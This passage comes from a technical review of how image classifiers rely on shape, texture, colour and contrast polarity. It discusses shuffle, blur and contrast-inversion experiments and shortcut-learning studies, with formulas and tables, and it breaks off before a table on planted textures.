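The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained for longer, on heavily altered images, and it kept 62% under the fine shuffle. Architecture therefore cannot explain the standard network's collapse. Modern training isn't sufficient either, since EfficientNet also had elaborate training and kept only 24%. The modern ResNet-50 may also have scored well because the shuffled test images resembled its training images, some of which had rectangles erased or pieces of other photographs pasted in. Burgert and colleagues list this overlap between training and test images among their study's limitations.

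The scoring rule accounts for some of the difference between people and networks. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, whereas people only had to pick the right category. When Burgert and colleagues instead accepted the network's highest-scoring category, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% under the fine shuffle, up from 28%. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, rose from 65% to 75%, almost the human figure.

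The edges between the shuffled squares may matter more. In a control test, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines between squares onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with the full shuffle, so roughly half of the loss occurred without any rearrangement. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines alone and 35% with the full shuffle, so the lines explain little of its loss. The lines are an imperfect control because they also interrupt some contours, but the 28% figure for the standard network probably overstates its dependence on local shape.

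The ordering of the cues holds beyond the 16 categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the fine shuffle, and 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions include corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall. Texture matters more in this test than in the smaller one, where the network kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing, presumably because it has to separate similar breeds and species instead of telling a dog from a truck.

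Kim and colleagues raise a different doubt about this suppression test. They examined how its results changed under four families of training that they expected to increase the use of shape. Two of the four, including training on images with distorted texture, produced no significant change. This is only modest evidence against the test, because those two may not have increased the use of shape as expected.

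### Medical and aerial images

Burgert and colleagues then altered images in the same ways to test ResNet-50 networks for three kinds of image, with five datasets of each kind, and corrected the scores for chance. Scores for everyday photographs again fell most when the squares were shuffled, and fell little when the pictures were smoothed or turned grey.

On medical images, removing colour greatly reduced performance for most datasets, but not for a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing did moderate harm on tissue slides and blood cells but little on photographs of retinas and skin lesions. Smoothing did substantial harm on all five satellite and aerial datasets, while shuffling did less harm there than on everyday photographs. This fits classes such as fields and residential areas, which are largely repeated patterns without a characteristic outline. Removing colour also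 hurt performance on these datasets, probably because colour correlates with the type of land cover.

Pretraining explains some of the difference between the three kinds of image. In the main comparison, the networks for everyday images were pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the medical and aerial ones were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues pretrained the aerial networks on ImageNet too, the performance loss from smoothing or greyscale fell by as much as 20% and the loss from shuffling rose slightly, but the broad pattern remained.

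A network that relies on colour may not need it. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026) trained networks on grey tissue slides from the outset. Within a single hospital's data, the best grey versions came within 0.04 of the colour versions on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. On slides from a hospital not included in training, one transformer scored 0.78 with grey images and 0.50 with colour. The stain and the scanner both affect a slide's colour, so a network that has learned one laboratory's colours can fail on another's. The grey results are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the most successful of several conversion methods, and the slides from the new hospital came from at most five patients. Still, colour seems to have been partly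 a shortcut here, even though it carries real diagnostic information.

Evidence from aerial images supports the same conclusion. *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology* (Haisch, Liesche-Starnecker and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison of networks that label each region of an aerial photograph. Colour improved the score by only 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points over grey. The large losses that Burgert and colleagues measured came from networks trained on colour images and then tested without colour.

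### Whether the operations do equal damage

Showing that a network relies more on shape than on texture requires comparing its loss in performance from shuffling with its loss from smoothing. That comparison is fair only if shuffling and smoothing remove similar amounts of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that nobody had checked whether they do. The pixel-level measures cannot be used to check this. When Jiang and colleagues moved a photograph five pixels sideways, the shape measures fell sharply, though the object was as easy to recognise as before.

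Their alternative, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), estimates how much harder an operation makes it to tell the categories apart. A fixed program, which is not a neural network, describes each photograph by the strength of its patterns at several scales, in each colour channel and in 21 regions of the picture. A standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories of intact photographs. In the resulting space of up to 15 dimensions, Jiang and colleagues compare the spread between categories with the spread within them:

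$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W} = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{cond}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the position of photograph *i*, *μ<sub>k</sub>* is the average position of the *n<sub>k</sub>* photographs in category *k*, and *μ* is the average position of all photographs. *J*<sub>clean</sub> is calculated from the intact photographs and *J*<sub>cond</sub> from the altered ones. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as separate in the altered photographs as in the intact ones.

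Suppose two pictures of cats and two of trucks are placed along one dimension. The intact cats lie at 1 and 3, and the trucks at 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so *S<sub>B</sub>* = 2 × 3² + 2 × 3² = 36. Every picture lies 1 from its own category's average, so *S<sub>W</sub>* = 4 and *J*<sub>clean</sub> = 9. After blurring, the cats lie at 2 and 4 and the trucks at 6 and 8. *S<sub>B</sub>* falls to 16, *S<sub>W</sub>* stays at 4, and *J*<sub>cond</sub> is 4. The SDI is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. Suppose an operation on shape also has an SDI of 0.56. A network that keeps 60% of its accuracy under the blur but 70% under the shape operation relies more on texture by this standard.

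Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to disrupt shape. Grid distortion warps the image smoothly, which avoids the hard edges created by shuffling squares. They applied both operations at many strengths to 800 photographs assembled using the procedure of Burgert and colleagues. Wherever the two operations had similar SDI values, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

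The matching, however, explains little of this reversal. In Jiang and colleagues' unmatched results, which use one representative strength of each operation, the blur already did more harm than the distortion to four of the five CNNs. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Only EfficientNet showed the reverse, keeping 75% under blur and 73% under distortion. The new conclusion therefore comes mainly from replacing the shuffle with a distortion and the bilateral filter with a blur. To show that unequal damage misled Burgert and colleagues, one would have to apply the index to the operations they used.

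Blur is also a poor way to isolate texture because it weakens edges too, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from weaker shape cues. Distortion affected texture less, leaving both texture measures above 80%.

Two operations with the same SDI damage the handcrafted description equally, but not necessarily the information a CNN uses. If the description survives blur better than a CNN's features do, the index will pair a strong blur with a mild distortion, and the CNN will appear to rely on texture. This may happen because the program shrinks every photograph to 128 × 128 pixels before describing it, which discards some of the fine detail that blur removes and that a network working at 224 × 224 pixels can still use.

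The index may also exaggerate how separate the intact categories are, because Jiang and colleagues fit the space and measure the separation on the same 800 photographs, each described by up to 512 numbers. With so many numbers, the method can fit chance features of these particular pictures, which would make almost any alteration look damaging. Three other formulas for separation gave broadly similar trends, but changing the formula does not remove either problem. Jiang and colleagues' objection to ranking cues by accuracy loss is sound, but their own ranking depends just as much on the choice of operations.

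They also compared the CNNs with five vision transformers. At the representative strengths, the transformers kept more accuracy on average than the CNNs, with 84% against 68% under blur and 84% against 72% under distortion. To test whether this advantage extends beyond classification, they used brain scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. For each person, they fitted linear models that predict activity across the visual cortex from a network's features for the same photograph. They then gave the network a blurred or distorted version and measured how much worse the unchanged linear models predicted brain activity. The predictions deteriorated less for transformers than for CNNs.

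The participants in the scanner saw only intact photographs. The experiment therefore measures how well a network's brain-relevant features withstand an alteration, but it cannot show whether the human brain responds similarly to the altered picture. One of the transformers was also a CLIP network, which was trained on different data from the CNNs, so the transformers' advantage may not come from their architecture.

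### Adding shading to retextured objects

Experimenters can also add a cue back to a picture that lacks it. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) did this with shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another, in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. These cues carry much of the information about an object's three-dimensional form, but many earlier tests removed them along with texture, leaving only a flat outline.

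Cutler and colleagues rendered 100 computer models from ten categories, such as elephant, mug and helmet, each from 12 directions. They combined each view with each of 100 textures taken from photographs of the same ten categories. In one set of 120,000 pictures, they multiplied the texture by the brightness of the rendered surface, so that an elephant covered in butterfly wing still looked three-dimensional. In a matching set, they filled the flat silhouette with the texture, so the two sets differ only in shading and shadows.

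Cutler and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a Swin transformer (which at first compares only nearby patches) and three versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. Shading raised the networks' average rate of shape answers from 35% to 46% and lowered texture answers from 27% to 19%. Even without shading, every network except Swin gave more shape answers than texture answers. They also tested 125 students, who named the shape correctly 87% of the time without shading and 92% with it, but named the texture correctly only 56% of the time without shading. The students were told which cue to report and the networks were not, so the comparison is not quite even. But even if both shape and texture answers counted as correct, the networks would score only about 61% without shading, well below the students' 87% for shape.

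The direction of view made the clearest difference. People recognised objects in typical views, from the front or the side, 95% of the time with or without shading. For unusual views, mostly from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. Shading raised the networks' accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points on typical views and 8 on unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, which helps most when the outline is ambiguous. They also infer that networks use shading as one more surface pattern, which helps most with views common in training photographs.

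People may have shown little or no benefit from shading on typical views because they already scored 95% without it, which left almost no room to improve. Harder pictures or shorter exposures would be a better test. The networks scored far below the maximum, so their results don't have this problem and do suggest that their gain from shading depends on familiarity.

After Cutler and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the vision transformer on shaded pictures in typical views, shading helped it slightly more on unusual views (92% with shading, 78% without) than on typical ones (98% and 86%), as it does for people. Since the earlier layers had not changed, they must already have encoded the shape information, and the original last layer had given it too little weight. The high scores do not show how well the network would recognize new objects, because the test used the same 100 object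 models as the retraining and many of the same pictures.

### What a loss of accuracy can mean

A network may fail on an altered picture that still contains enough information to classify it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 77% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the first network failed because it had never seen such pictures.

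Sometimes the alteration itself suggests a wrong answer. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares of photographs and found that a ResNet-50's answers shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, its answers had little connection with the object. A vision transformer can leave the missing patches out of its calculation, and one tested in this way usually kept its answer or gave a related one. A CNN cannot do this because its filters need a complete picture. Patch-based tests can therefore exaggerate how much more CNNs depend on the missing content than transformers do, since part of the difference comes from how they handle the gaps. After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 with half the squares missing, its answers became much more stable.

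Retraining a network on the altered images can show whether accuracy fell because the images lost information or because they were unfamiliar. If accuracy stays low after retraining, the operation probably removed something the task requires. If accuracy recovers, the task doesn't require the cue, as with colour in the tissue slides. The original network may still have depended on that cue, because the retrained network may have learned to use others that the original ignored.

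Experimenters can deal with redundant cues by removing several at once. When Burgert and colleagues did this to everyday photographs, networks kept the most accuracy with only shape left, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour. This supports their ranking of the cues, though it relies on the same operations as before.

Comparing people with networks under a single operation avoids the problem of unequal damage, because both see the same pictures. The standard ResNet-50's performance fell more than people's did under all four of Burgert's operations, and this can be established without a common scale for shape and texture. However, the comparison does not remove the effect of experience. People have seen grey photographs and blurred or partly hidden objects all their lives, while the standard ResNet-50 had trained on ordinary photographs altered only by cropping, resizing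 and mirroring.

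## Contrast inversion of digits, signs and objects

Contrast inversion replaces each pixel value *x* with *x*\* = 1 − *x*. Repeating the operation restores the original image, so inversion, unlike shuffling or smoothing, destroys no information. Missing information therefore cannot explain a network's failure on an inverted image. Some researchers have used contrast inversion to test whether networks recognise objects by shape, but it tests something narrower.

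### What changes and what stays the same

Edges keep their position and steepness, and something similar holds for patterns at every scale. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of light and dark waves, each with its own spatial frequency, or number of cycles across the picture. For every frequency *f* other than zero,

$$\mathcal{F}[x^*](f) = -\mathcal{F}[x](f)$$

so each wave keeps its amplitude, while its peaks and troughs trade places. The zero frequency represents average brightness, which goes from *m* to 1 − *m*, so a mostly black picture becomes mostly white.

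Contrast inversion also makes shading misleading. A ball lit from above has a bright top and a dark underside, but in the negative its underside and shadow are bright.

Contrast inversion preserves the size of differences between pixel values, but pixel values are not proportional to the light a screen emits. On a typical display, emitted light rises roughly as the pixel value to the power 2.2. Inversion turns a step from 0.1 to 0.2 into a step from 0.9 to 0.8, which is the same size in a network's input but about eight times as large in emitted light. The eye partly compensates because it is more sensitive to small differences in dim light, but inversion still does not change the image in exactly the same way for a person as for a network.

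Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, also tested pictures with reversed hues but unchanged lightness. They converted the pictures to a colour format with one channel for luminance and two for colour, multiplied the colour channels by −1 and converted them back, using measurements of their monitor to keep luminance the same. Six people and three CNNs trained on ImageNet sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories about equally well. Reversed hues alone are therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between networks and people on full negatives.

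### Why an edge filter can fall silent

For a CNN filter with weights *w* and an added constant *b*, called the bias, the response to a patch *x* is

$$a(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and its response to the contrast-inverted patch is

$$a(x^*) = w \cdot (1 - x) + b = \textstyle\sum w + 2b - a(x)$$

The weights of an edge filter typically sum to about zero, so a uniform area produces no response. If the bias is also zero, the formula reduces to *a*(*x*\*) = −*a*(*x*), and the response changes sign. Most CNNs then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

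Take a patch of two pixels, (0.2, 0.8), and the filter (−1, 1), which detects edges with the lighter side on the right. The response is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. Contrast inversion turns the patch into (0.8, 0.2), the response becomes −0.6, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The edge has not moved, but this filter no longer passes on any sign of it. The table shows what leaves the ReLU for this filter and some variants:

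| Filter | Output for (0.2, 0.8) | Output for (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), no bias | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, −1), no bias | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum of the two outputs above | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (−1, 1), bias 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

With a large positive bias, the response weakens but does not disappear. A filter whose weights do not sum to zero also responds to the change in brightness. For example, the filter (1, 1) gives 0.2 on a uniform dark patch of (0.1, 0.1) and 1.8 on its negative.

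The sum in the third row is the same for both patches, so a CNN can recognise an edge of either polarity if it has both mirrored filters and a later layer weights them equally. But training only on white-on-black digits does not reward a network for treating a black digit on white as the same digit, so it may fail on negatives.

### Signs, digits and small photographs

In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) measured how badly CNNs of the time failed on negatives. They trained small CNNs on ordinary images from three datasets and tested them on both ordinary images and negatives. The datasets were a set of German traffic signs of 43 kinds, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and CIFAR-10's tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

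| Observer and test images | Ordinary | Contrast-inverted |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, colour signs | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| People, colour signs | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| CNN, grey signs | 98.1% | 12.3% |
| People, grey signs | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| CNN, digits | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| 5-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | 78.2% | 38.6% |
| 9-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 47.9% |

Random guessing would score about 3.8% on the signs, so the network still did slightly better than chance. The grey signs are the most useful control in the table because they had no hues to reverse. The network had also trained on grey signs and did just as badly on the inverted ones, so reversing lightness was enough to cause the failure.

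The CNNs did better on negatives of CIFAR-10 images. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training images, since training on birds of many colours may make a network rely less on colour. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in the number of classes and the complexity of the images. Adding variety through shifted and mirrored copies of the training digits did not help. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 99%, but accuracy on negatives fell from 35% to 12%.

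Networks trained only on negatives learned to recognise them but did poorly on ordinary images. CNNs therefore have trouble generalising from one contrast polarity to the other, rather than any inherent difficulty with negatives.

The human figures come from ten people, who did not know that some of the signs would be negatives. They could compare the test images with an example of each of the 43 signs, whereas the network had only what it had learned in training. This makes the comparison uneven, but it can hardly explain a gap of 85 percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues attribute people's success to their preference for shape, noting that only one sign is an octagon and only one is a diamond. But many of the others are round or triangular, so people must also have recognised the symbols inside. Contrast inversion does, however, impair people's recognition of faces, as Zhao, Parde and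 Tong note in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*.

### Equal on ordinary images, different on negatives

A year later, the same group asked whether a CNN needs to tolerate contrast inversion to do well on ordinary images. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), they trained a CNN with six convolutional layers in three ways. The first version saw only ordinary images. The second saw ordinary images and negatives, all correctly labeled. The third also saw both, but they moved the label of every negative up by one, so a white 3 on black was labeled 3 and a black 3 on white was labeled 4.

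| Test | Ordinary images only | Negatives with correct labels | Negatives with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, negatives | 28.3% | 99.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 79.7% | 78.3% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, negatives | 38.7% | 78.5% | 4.2% |

In the rows for negatives, an answer counts as correct if it names the true class. The last network had learned shifted labels for negatives, such as "bird" for the negative of a car in CIFAR-10. Scored by those labels, it reached 99.5% on the digits and 75.7% on CIFAR-10.

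All three networks are equally accurate on ordinary digits, so the standard test does not distinguish them. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that CNNs do not rely on shape by design, and describe the network with shifted labels as one they guided towards colour. But this network used shape extremely well, even though it scored 0% on negatives. The digits all have the same two shades, so shade alone cannot separate a white 3 from a white 8. To answer "4" for a black 3, the network has to use both the digit's shape and its polarity.

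### Recognising negatives of a class never seen in negative

The network trained on correctly labelled negatives might have learned the white and black versions of each digit separately. To check, Hosseini and colleagues trained the CNN on all the ordinary images and on the negatives of nine classes, then tested it on negatives of the tenth. They did this for each of the ten classes and averaged the results.

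The outcome depended on batch normalisation, a step that rescales the responses inside a network. During training, it takes each response *a*, subtracts the mean *μ* of that response over a small batch of images and divides by the standard deviation *σ*. It then applies a scale *γ* and a shift *β*, which the network learns:

$$\hat{a} = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

With batch normalisation, the CNN recognised 97.7% of the negative images of the left-out class on MNIST and 75.8% on CIFAR-10. Without it, the figures were 0% and 15.6%.

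The score of 0% is below the 10% expected from guessing, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain it. A shortcut in the training set probably contributed. If the left-out digit was 9, for example, no negative in the training set was labelled 9, so a light background always meant that the digit was not 9. The CNN with batch normalisation reached 97.7% even though the training data supported this misleading rule.

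Comparing the 75.8% for CIFAR-10 with the 38.7% for a network that had seen no negatives overstates the improvement. The 38.7% came from new photographs, whereas the negatives of the left-out class were made from training photographs that the network already classified perfectly in their ordinary form. The 75.8% should therefore be compared with 100%. This difference matters little for MNIST, where a network trained only on ordinary digits recognised 28.3% of the negatives made from new images and 29.1% of those made from training images.

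Hosseini and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable when the images change, but they did not isolate this mechanism. Networks normally use averages stored during training when they classify new pictures, so batch normalisation probably changed what the CNN learned rather than simply correcting the brightness of each negative. Batch normalisation was not enough for fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for every pixel and scored 0% on the left-out digits with or without it. Two other common techniques for preventing overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large weights, made no difference to the CNN. All of these results come from one small architecture, and vision transformers usually rely on a different kind of normalisation, so the results do not establish that batch normalisation is a general requirement.

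### Carrying the tolerance over to other images

Tolerance to contrast inversion learned on one dataset can transfer to another. Hosseini and colleagues trained the CNN on ordinary MNIST digits together with ordinary and contrast-inverted letters from notMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many fonts. The network recognised 99.8% of contrast-inverted digits, though it had seen none in training. It made no difference whether the letters had their own labels or shared the digits' labels, so that "A" and "0" counted as the same class.

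With separate labels for letters and digits, adding between 10 and 100 contrast-inverted letters to the training set lowered accuracy on contrast-inverted digits from 28.3% to 0%. With 10,000 ordinary and contrast-inverted letters, accuracy reached 99%. The same kind of shortcut probably explains the drop, since every contrast-inverted image in the training set was a letter and the network could learn to label all such images as letters. It is less clear why adding more letters led the network away from this rule, which still fitted the training data perfectly. More varied examples seem to favour a shared solution. In another experiment, 10,000 contrast-inverted digits drawn from eight classes improved accuracy on the remaining classes more than the same number drawn from four.

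The tolerance also persisted after further training. A CNN trained first on letters of both polarities and then only on ordinary digits recognised 95.4% of contrast-inverted digits. When the letters in the first stage had shifted labels, the figure was about 30%, no better than for a network that started from scratch. The network therefore needed labels that encouraged it to treat both polarities alike, as well as exposure to negatives.

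Hosseini and colleagues found that learning to recognise contrast-inverted images did not transfer between random noise and letters or digits. They generated pictures of random noise and gave them random labels. When they added these pictures and their negatives to a training set of ordinary digits, accuracy on contrast-inverted digits stayed at about 30%. They also trained a network on ordinary and contrast-inverted letters along with ordinary noise pictures. It scored 10%, which is chance, on the negatives of the noise pictures. A network that ignored polarity altogether would have recognised these too, so this one had learned something more specific that worked for the strokes of letters and digits but not for arbitrary patterns of pixels.

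### What failure and success can establish

When a network fails on negatives, its answers depend on something that contrast inversion changes, such as polarity, average brightness or colour. Testing on grey images rules out hue. The shifted labels demonstrate that this failure does not mean the network ignores shape. An edge filter that responds only when the lighter side is on the right still indicates where the edge is, and a network can build a detailed description of an object's shape from such filters, though that description may apply to only one polarity.

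Success on negatives also does not show that a network recognises objects by shape. Contrast inversion preserves the fine pattern of fur or brickwork as well as the outline, so a network that used only small patches could pass the test if it treated the two polarities alike. Hosseini and colleagues' proposal to use accuracy on negatives as a measure of shape bias is therefore mistaken, since neither high nor low accuracy shows whether a network relies on shape. The test measures tolerance to changes in polarity, brightness and colour.

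Training on negatives raised the same architecture's accuracy on contrast-inverted digits from 28.3% to 99.5% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary ones. The network's dependence on polarity therefore came from the training data, not from convolution. But learning to cope with negatives may not prepare a network for other changes. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white. It then performed at chance on images with uniform noise, in which every pixel shifts by a random amount, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

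All of these CNNs are tiny by current standards, so their results are a poor guide to how today's large vision-language models would handle contrast inversion. There seem to be no published tests of those models on contrast-inverted signs or everyday objects. Web training images probably include photographic negatives, X-rays and white-on-black drawings, and some training methods also invert the contrast of images at random. If a large model did well on such a test, researchers would need to know how many inverted images it was trained on before concluding that it had developed the tolerance from ordinary pictures.

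### Polarity in the visual cortex and in the layers of a CNN

In animals' visual systems, on-centre cells become more active when light falls on the middle of the small area they respond to, and off-centre cells become more active when the middle darkens. Together the two cover both contrast polarities, much like the mirrored pair of filters (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Freeman (2026) notes in *Making neural networks more neural* that species from flies to primates have these separate pathways and that deep networks typically lack them. A CNN can learn such filter pairs, but its design doesn't guarantee them.

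*Contrast inversion reveals hierarchical asymmetries of contrast processing* (2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, compares how macaque monkeys and CNNs represent contrast polarity at successive stages of visual processing. The monkeys viewed colour images and their negatives while Neuropixels, thin probes that record from many cells at once, measured the activity of their neurons. The recordings covered areas from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late area important for recognising objects. Activity in the early areas carried little information about polarity, but the signal grew stronger in later areas and peaked in IT. CNNs instead represented polarity strongly in the first layer, lost it in the intermediate layers and partly recovered it later.

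The signal is strong in a CNN's first layer because an edge filter followed by a ReLU responds to one polarity and not to the other. For the early cortex, a partial explanation may be that V1 contains many "complex cells", which respond to an edge whichever side is lighter, roughly like the sum of two mirrored filters.

Polarity seemed to disappear in the middle layers of the CNNs and reappear in later ones. Each layer in these networks receives only what earlier layers pass on, so a later layer cannot recover information that is gone. The middle layers must therefore still have carried polarity, in a form that the analysis did not detect.

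The polarity signal in macaque IT is strong. If human vision resembles the macaque's, late visual areas distinguish an object from its negative quite clearly, and people can name the object anyway. This counts against the simple explanation that people recognise inverted traffic signs because the brain discards polarity early and recognises what is left. The recordings show that IT encodes polarity, but not how much the animal relies on it to recognise an object.

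Building the early stages of vision into a network is one way to test whether they matter. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, gave CNNs a fixed bank of Gabor filters, striped patches that are a standard model of V1 cells. These networks were about 20 to 35% more accurate than ordinary ones on new test images unlike those in training. The gain suggests that the first layer affects how well a network performs on unfamiliar images, but it does not measure tolerance to contrast inversion alone.

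## Experiments that change the training data

Tests on a trained network can show which cue it relies on, but rarely why. To find the cause, some researchers plant cues in the training images, so that they know how often each cue indicates the right answer, and then see which ones the network learns. Others alter ordinary photographs or change the task.

### Reliable cues and easy cues

A cue's predictiveness is how often it gives the right label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues asked what makes one solution easier to learn than another. Research on availability addresses this question.

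Hermann and Lampinen made 100,000 pictures using ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets two of these properties always went together, so that every triangle was red, for example, and either property was enough to predict the label. After AlexNet trained on pictures where shape and colour went together, decoders recovered colour from its activity almost perfectly. They recovered shape less well, and in some layers less well than before training. When shape and texture went together, the network favoured shape. In both cases it favoured the cue that was easier to decode from the untrained network. Texture was the least favoured of the three, which again suggests that the usual preference for texture comes from ImageNet.

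Networks can also favor an easy cue over a more reliable one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen replaced the pictures with 32-digit binary strings. Half of each string held a cue that a single linear layer can read. The other half held a cue that depends on combinations of digits and matched the label 90% of the time. A small network favored the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time.

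To vary the two properties separately, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave each training example a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two hidden values, one for the core cue and one for the shortcut. Each value *z<sub>i</sub>* comes from a bell curve centred on +*μ<sub>i</sub>* or −*μ<sub>i</sub>*, depending on the label. The sign of the value is therefore a guess at the label, and the predictiveness of the cue is

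$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]$$

They then multiplied each value by an amplification *a<sub>i</sub>* and mixed both into an input of 100 numbers. Amplification makes a cue more available without making it right more often, so an optimal classifier would ignore amplification, but neural networks did not. In one case, the core cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right 85% of the time, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and this excess reliance grew with the number of layers.

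Hermann and colleagues also derived this bias mathematically for a very wide network with two layers. A purely linear network has no bias towards the stronger cue. With ReLUs, the network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

A predictiveness of 90% corresponds to *μ* = 1.28, and 85% corresponds to *μ* = 1.04. By this rule, the less reliable cue dominates once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the more reliable one. The derivation rests on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative. The derivation therefore establishes the direction of the bias in an idealised network but not its size.

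In images, a cue can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less reliable. They found a similar pattern in pictures of birds against land or water. The bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time, but as the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the two didn't match fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some accuracy. This effect of size may explain why a network learns grass instead of cows, since grass usually fills more of the picture.

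A shortcut's availability and predictiveness are hard to separate outside datasets designed for that purpose. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability in trained networks and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label. High measured availability may therefore partly reflect predictiveness.

### Equally reliable cues in simple shapes and faces

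In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made all the cues in the training data equally predictive. Every object in class 1 might be a small red square, and every object in class 2 a large blue ellipse. They then tested the network on all combinations of size, colour and shape, and counted how often its answer matched each cue. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

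A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all came close to 100% for colour. To explain this, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels for each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The ResNet-20 relied on the cues in the same order, with colour first. They argue that far more parameter settings implement simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

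As a check, they took networks that had learned to use size, shape or orientation, disturbed their parameters and retrained them on images in which all the cues agreed. After larger disturbances, these networks shifted towards using colour, whereas networks that had started with colour continued to use it. However, reliance on shape persisted through larger disturbances than reliance on size, the reverse of their order in the complexity estimates. Complexity therefore predicts colour's dominance better than it predicts the exact ranking of the cues.

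A repeat of the main experiment used small photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, with two groups for each attribute. The networks' answers matched ethnicity most often, then gender, then age. When ethnicity no longer predicted the label, the answers matched gender most often. None of the three attributes fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks must also have used some unlabelled cue.

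Scimeca and colleagues conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour. The experiment does not establish this, because ethnicity labels also correlate with facial geometry and hair. These networks also learned to sort faces into two groups, not to tell individuals apart. The result is a reason to test whether face matchers rely on such attributes, but it is not evidence that they do.

### A texture whose reliability can be adjusted

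Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how often a planted texture matched the label. They propose that a network becomes dependent on a cue that is highly reliable while its decision rule is forming. If there are *K* classes and the texture *T* matches the class *Y* with probability *p*, the texture carries

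$$I = p\log_2(Kp) + (1-p)\log_2\frac{K(1-p)}{K-1}$$

bits of information about the class. This is zero when the texture matches only by chance, and log<sub>2</sub> *K* when it always matches.

Their main test blended one of ten textures into each CIFAR-10 photograph. They took seven existing ways of representing an image, from raw pixels to the features of large pretrained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. The table gives average results, with the information calculated from the formula:

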